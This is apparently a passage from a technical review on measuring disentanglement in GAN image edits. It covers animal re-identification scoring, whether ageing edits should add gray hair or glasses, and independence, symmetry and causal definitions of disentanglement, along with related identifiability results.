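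A high score can also be misleading, because a network may match animals by their background or silhouette, as Upadhyay, Algasov and colleagues (2026) point out in *CounterFactual Retrieval for Evidence-Aware Individual Animal Identification*. They test each network on the full image, on the animal alone, and on what remains when the animal's features are hidden. The same test would be useful before scoring GAN edits, because a network that relies on the background could give a high similarity score to images of two different dogs on the same lawn.

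The best network also depends on the species. *Multispecies Animal Re-ID Using a Large Community-Curated Dataset* (2024) introduced MiewID and compared it with MegaDescriptor on 33 species absent from both networks' training data. For bottlenose dolphins, MiewID's top match was correct 71.5% of the time and MegaDescriptor's 17.7%. For blue whales, each network's top match was correct about 20% of the time.

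*Finer-Personalization Rank* (Kilrain, Carlyn and colleagues, 2025) used MiewID to score generated images of animals. It tested seven personalisation models, which make new pictures of a particular subject from reference photographs. Personalisation differs from moving a latent code along a GAN direction, but both raise the question of whether the output still shows the same individual.

One study used images of cows, zebras, tigers, giraffes and leopards, whose markings differ between individuals. It compared each generated image with a gallery of real photographs showing ten individuals of the same species. The score, mean average precision, is high when photographs of the correct individual rank near the top.

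The results for real photographs show why a ranking is better than a similarity score alone. CLIP gave pairs of photographs of the same animal an average similarity of 0.93, but its ranking score was only 0.49. MiewID had a lower average similarity, 0.65, and a higher ranking score, 0.80. CLIP also gave high similarities to different animals of the same species, so a high score was weak evidence that two photographs showed the same animal.

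MiewID's average ranking score fell to about 0.35 when the queries were generated images. In one example, a generated zebra had nearly perfect CLIP similarity to the original but different stripes. Kilrain and colleagues warn that a model can get an almost perfect score by copying the reference image.

This test would need adapting for GAN directions because a generated dog has no other photographs. One could put the unedited image in a gallery with other generated dogs of the same breed and check whether the edited image still matches the unedited one best. One would first have to remove the backgrounds, since the edited and unedited images usually share one.

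As with faces, an identity score for animals needs attribute measurements alongside it. PetFace labels dogs by breed and sex, but it has colour labels only for other animals. *FocusDPO* (2025), a paper on personalised image generation, has a broader checklist for comparing two animal images, which covers coat, markings, body proportions, eyes and tail. But the checklist allows small changes in pose by design, and it treats features that aren't visible as unchanged. An edit that closed a dog's eyes could therefore be scored as leaving their colour unchanged.

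## What should count as changing only one attribute

All the measures so far depend on a list of attributes or on a recognition network, and neither specifies which changes belong together. CelebA has a label for gray hair, so a classifier trained on it records graying as a side effect of an ageing edit. CelebA has no label for wrinkles, so deeper wrinkles may go unrecorded. Yet most people would expect an older face to have both.

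### Different readings of "older"

Participants in the GANravel study had to decide for themselves what "older" meant. Evirgen and Chen report that some found directions for wrinkled faces and others for white hair. Evirgen and Chen list this as a limitation because it makes the age task harder to compare with earlier work. A direction that whitened hair without changing the skin would be a clean edit to a participant who took "older" to mean white hair, but a failed ageing edit to one who took it to mean wrinkles.

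The StyleSpace results suggest the generator has no single control for age either. Wu and colleagues started with the 40 CelebA attributes and dropped 14 that were rare in the generated faces, too subjective (such as "attractive") or too neutral (such as a slightly open mouth). For each of the other 26, they examined the 30 channels their search ranked highest.

| Single-channel control | Attributes |
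|---|---|
| Found (16) | Black hair, gray hair, blond hair, wavy hair, receding hairline, bangs, goatee, sideburns, double chin, smiling, gender, hat, eyeglasses, earrings, lipstick, suit or tie |
| Not found (10) | Young, chubby, high cheekbones, bags under eyes, big nose, big lips, arched eyebrows, bushy eyebrows, brown hair, straight hair |

Wu and colleagues explain the failures by correlations with other visible attributes. High cheekbones go with smiling, for example, and bags under the eyes go with eye size. The "young" attribute correlates with wrinkles, eyeglasses and gray hair, which have their own channels.

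That explanation doesn't cover every failure. The first search missed channels for arched and bushy eyebrows, which a different search found by looking at which region of the face each channel affects. The 16 successes also aren't all cases of one channel controlling one attribute. Eyeglasses have four channels, black and blond hair share one, and Wu and colleagues mark the earrings channel as entangled with gender. CelebA's labels and the generator's controls divide up a face differently, so anyone judging an edit has to choose which division to use.

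### One dimension per factor

The strictest definition of disentanglement requires a one-to-one match between the factors c that vary in the images and the coordinates of the code z. The matrix of derivatives ∂zᵢ/∂cⱼ must then have exactly one non-zero entry in each row and column. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) expresses the same condition as a graph with one link from each factor to its own coordinate. The link can be non-linear, so the coordinate for age may stretch or compress the age scale, but it can't depend on any other factor.

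By this definition, an ageing edit that adds gray hair is entangled if gray hair counts as a separate factor, but may not be if gray hair is only part of looking older. The definition doesn't determine which factors should count as separate. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) points out that the strict version often applies only to toy datasets with predefined factors.

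A long list can also make a clean edit impossible. Suppose that graying, wrinkles and sagging skin fully determine how old a face looks. A list containing those three and apparent age has four entries, but only three can vary freely, and nobody can change apparent age while holding the other three fixed. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) defines the effective dimensionality of such a list as

d_eff = d − k

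where d is the number of factors and k is the number of independent constraints linking them. Here it is 4 − 1 = 3. The paper argues that metrics which treat every factor as free are misspecified in such cases. CelebA has a simple example: it labels both "goatee" and "no beard", so an edit that adds a goatee to a clean-shaven face should change both labels.

*Mechanistic Independence* (2025) defines disentanglement by comparing changes in the image instead of the latent code. A generator is disentangled if varying one learned factor changes the image exactly as varying the corresponding true factor or factors would. A local version of the definition needs to hold only in a neighbourhood of each starting point, so it suits directions that are clean for short edits but not for long ones. Applying the definition to age still requires deciding how varying a person's true age would change their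 hair.

### Statistical independence

Another approach requires the coordinates of the code to be independent across the dataset:

p(z) = p(z₁)p(z₂)…p(z_d)

Several training methods encourage the dimensions of the code to be independent by penalising total correlation, which measures how far the distribution of the whole code is from the product of the distributions of its individual dimensions.

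Independence gives a surprising verdict on gray hair. Let a be age and g be grayness, each with variance 1, and suppose they are jointly Gaussian with a correlation of 0.6. They can't serve as independent coordinates themselves, but these two can:

z₁ = a

z₂ = (g − 0.6a)/0.8

The coordinate z₂ measures how gray people are for their age. Rearranging gives g = 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂, so raising age by one unit while holding z₂ fixed raises grayness by 0.6. An ageing edit should therefore turn hair gray at the average rate in the photographs. By the same reasoning, it should also add glasses at the average rate, which Evirgen and Chen would call entanglement.

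### Symmetry

*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) starts from transformations instead of a list of factors. In its example, an object on a grid can move horizontally, move vertically or change colour. Each transformation changes only one aspect of the object. Together they form a group, a set of transformations that can be combined and undone.

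A representation f, which assigns a code to each state w of the world, is disentangled if it meets two conditions. First, transforming the world and then encoding it must give the same code as encoding it and then transforming the code:

f(g·w) = g·f(w)

Second, if the group splits into independent subgroups G₁ × … × Gₙ, the code space must split into matching subspaces Z₁ ⊕ … ⊕ Zₙ, and each subgroup must change only its own subspace.

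A subspace can have several dimensions, so age doesn't need a single channel. If one subgroup contains all the changes that come with ageing, its subspace includes both gray hair and wrinkles, and an ageing edit that changes both is clean. If graying and wrinkling have separate subgroups, the same edit is entangled. Higgins and colleagues accept that the same code can be disentangled for one way of splitting the group and entangled for another. They assume that the world has a natural split, which an agent might discover by acting on the world, but they leave finding it to future work.

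Their definition does rule out some splits. Rotating an object by 90 degrees about one axis and then another gives a different result from doing it in the opposite order, so rotations in three dimensions don't divide into independent subgroups for the three axes. Turning a head 25 degrees and then tilting it 10 degrees gives a pose about 4 degrees away from the one produced by tilting first. Re-scoring treats pitch and yaw as separate attributes, which is only an approximation, though a reasonable one for small movements.

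### Cause and effect

Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, define disentanglement by how the data came about. Each factor Gᵢ depends on its own noise Nᵢ and possibly on some shared outside causes Cᵢ, called confounders, and the factors together produce the image X:

Gᵢ = fᵢ(Cᵢ, Nᵢ)

X = g(G₁, …, G_K, Nₓ)

The factors are allowed to be correlated, but not to cause one another. Suter and colleagues give the example of a 3D printer that can make certain shapes only in some colours. Shape and colour are correlated among the printed objects, but repainting an object doesn't change its shape. In their notation, the condition is p(gᵢ | do(Gⱼ = g)) = p(gᵢ), where "do" means setting Gⱼ from outside instead of observing it.

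Age and gray hair can't both be factors in this model, because ageing causes graying. A natural extension is to count a change as entanglement only if the target attribute doesn't cause it. SC2GAN comes close to this when it describes entanglement as a change in "causally independent attributes". Gray hair and wrinkles would then be acceptable results of an ageing edit.

Glasses are a harder case. Chen and colleagues treat age and eyeglasses as correlated but not causally related. However, ageing makes it harder to focus on nearby objects, so many people start wearing glasses. Glasses are therefore a plausible effect of the target if the edit is meant to show how someone will look in 30 years, but a side effect if it is meant to show an older face with the same accessories. A causal definition has to specify which chains of cause and effect the edit should follow.

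The same choice arises when fitting a direction. In Suter and colleagues' model, one can estimate the effect of setting a factor by holding the others fixed and averaging over them:

p(x | do(Gⱼ = g)) = ∫ p(x | Gⱼ = g, r) p(r) dr

where r stands for all the other factors. For glasses, this means comparing people of the same age and gender with and without them. The balanced samples of Doubinsky's group do something similar, though they give every combination about equal weight instead of its natural frequency. But balancing gray hair when fitting an age direction would compare old and young people with the same hair colour, and so remove graying from the direction. Anyone who considers graying part of ageing should leave it unbalanced.

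Balancing a sample on broad labels can also leave correlations within those labels. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) extends the causal model so that an attribute can take several forms, called modes, which may be correlated with other attributes. If the old men in a sample are mostly bald and the old women mostly gray-haired, the age direction would include some baldness even with equal numbers of each, and would apply it to women.

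The table compares the verdicts on three edits.

| Definition | Ageing adds gray hair | Ageing adds glasses | Graying adds wrinkles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dimension per factor | Entangled if gray hair is a separate factor | Entangled | Entangled if wrinkles are a separate factor |
| Statistical independence | Can be clean at the average rate | Can be clean at the average rate | Can be clean at the average rate |
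| Symmetry | Clean if ageing and graying share a subgroup | Entangled if glasses have their own subgroup | Entangled if the two have separate subgroups |
| Causal, as extended here | Clean | Depends on which effects the edit should include | Entangled |

Only the causal definition treats ageing and graying differently based on which one causes the other. Ageing turns hair gray, but dyeing hair gray doesn't wrinkle skin. Angles between editing directions can't capture that difference, but Attribute Dependency could if researchers removed gray hair from the list of non-target attributes for age edits and kept age on the list for gray-hair edits.

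### Why images alone can't identify the factors

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no algorithm can discover the true factors behind arbitrary data without assumptions about both the model and the data. Replacing these choices with an algorithm that learns the factors from photographs would therefore still require assumptions.

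Their theorem concerns a code z with at least two coordinates, all independent. There are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, although every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z. The proof constructs them:

1. Replace each coordinate with its percentile, which gives independent numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile to the matching value of a standard Gaussian.
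3. Rotate or reflect the result with a matrix that has no zero entries. A standard Gaussian looks the same from every angle, so the distribution stays the same, but each new coordinate mixes all the old ones.
4. Reverse steps 2 and 1 on each coordinate.

Suppose age a and smiling s are independent standard Gaussians. Then (a + s)/√2 and (a − s)/√2 are also independent standard Gaussians. A generator that takes this mixed pair as input can first recover a and s, so it can produce the same faces with the same frequencies as a generator that takes a and s directly. An algorithm that sees only the faces can't determine which pair was the input. If the code it learns matches one pair, that code is entangled with respect to the other.

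The theorem doesn't show that unsupervised methods must fail in practice. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the theorem ignores any structure real data may have, and that some models may naturally learn the right factors. But Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets and found that the random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They also found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels.

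The theorem doesn't apply to most of the editing directions in this literature, because they were found or named using labels or human judgment. Even with GANSpace, a person has to pick out a direction and call it "gray hair", which is also supervision.

Labels for the target attribute alone don't identify a clean direction. Imagine a space with one coordinate for age and another for glasses. The directions (0, 1) and (0.5, 1) both raise the glasses score by 1, and you need information about age to tell that the second also makes the face older. InterFaceGAN chooses the direction perpendicular to its boundary, which is an assumption about the geometry of the space. GANravel relies on users to notice the ageing, so any unwanted change they overlook can remain in the direction.

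### When the factors are correlated

The theorem covers independent factors, where disentangled and entangled codes can fit the data equally well. When factors are correlated, an entangled code can fit better. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with foot length and body height. A model with a separate, independent coordinate for each would generate short people with huge feet far more often than they occur. The paper proves that, if a smooth one-to-one map connects the factors to the code, a model with independent coordinates can exactly match the distribution of correlated data only if its code is entangled.

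The result is relevant to StyleGAN's Z space because that space has independent coordinates, and Karras and colleagues' example of the missing long-haired men follows similar logic. But Träuble and colleagues experimented on a different kind of model. They trained 4,260 variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a code and reconstruct the image from that code, on simple images in which they could set the correlations themselves.

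In pictures of coloured 3D shapes, they correlated an object's size with the viewing angle. Their entanglement score for that pair rose from 0.08 with no correlation to 0.13, 0.26 and 0.38 as the correlation grew stronger. The median for the uncorrelated pairs stayed at about 0.09. In a typical strongly correlated case, one coordinate changed size and angle together, following their correlation in the data, and another captured departures from that pattern, much like "age" and "gray for one's age" above.

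Standard metrics averaged over all the factors didn't reveal the problem, so the robustness results in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) call for caution. The paper trains a model to find parts that it can recombine into valid images, without penalising correlations between them. The model's DCI score fell only from 0.84 to about 0.80 when the data included correlated pairs of factors, but the robustness test reports only whole-model scores, which could hide entanglement in a single pair.

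Träuble and colleagues used 100 labelled images to fit a linear correction to the two entangled coordinates, which cut the score from 0.38 to 0.17. Using 10,000 labels lowered it only to 0.15. One model could also reconstruct combinations of size and angle missing from its training data. So, at least for simple shapes, a code can be entangled even when the network can generate the missing combinations.

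### Realism or control

An edit can preserve the correlations in the data or break them. The argument for preserving them is that they help make an image believable. Träuble and colleagues acknowledge that a model that learns the correlations can produce new examples like its training data. Someone who asks for an older face probably wants the hair, skin and eyelids to age together, and the GANravel participants who chose white hair evidently saw it as a sign of age.

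Breaking correlations can also weaken the intended edit. Chen and colleagues point out that removing a strongly correlated attribute from a direction often leaves only a trivial change in the target. They also tried ageing a child by changing only some of the W+ layers. This avoided adding glasses, partly because it didn't fully age the face, which lacked sagging cheeks and drooping eyelids.

Träuble and colleagues give three reasons to separate correlated factors anyway. The correlations may differ in the next dataset, users may want combinations that are rare or absent in the training data, and decisions about people shouldn't depend on a protected attribute through its correlation with something else. The second reason applies most directly to editing. Chen and colleagues want to generate images of old people without glasses and men with lipstick, and a direction that follows the averages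 in the photographs makes both harder to produce.

Separate controls are also more practical because a user can combine one for wrinkles with one for gray hair, but can't easily separate the effects of a single ageing control. But a user combining separate controls has to know how much of each change looks natural, and some signs of ageing may have no control of their own. For a general-purpose editor, offering both kinds of control seems better than making every direction meet one standard.

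This choice could also affect the measures. Suppose one ageing edit raises the gray hair logit by 0.6 standard deviations and changes none of the other 29 non-target attributes, while another raises only the glasses logit, by 0.3. Their mean-AD scores are 0.02 and 0.01, so the edit that adds glasses looks less entangled. If graying counts as part of ageing, the first score becomes 0 and the order reverses. Researchers would need to decide before seeing the results which changes to exempt, because they could explain almost any side effect afterwards as part of getting older.
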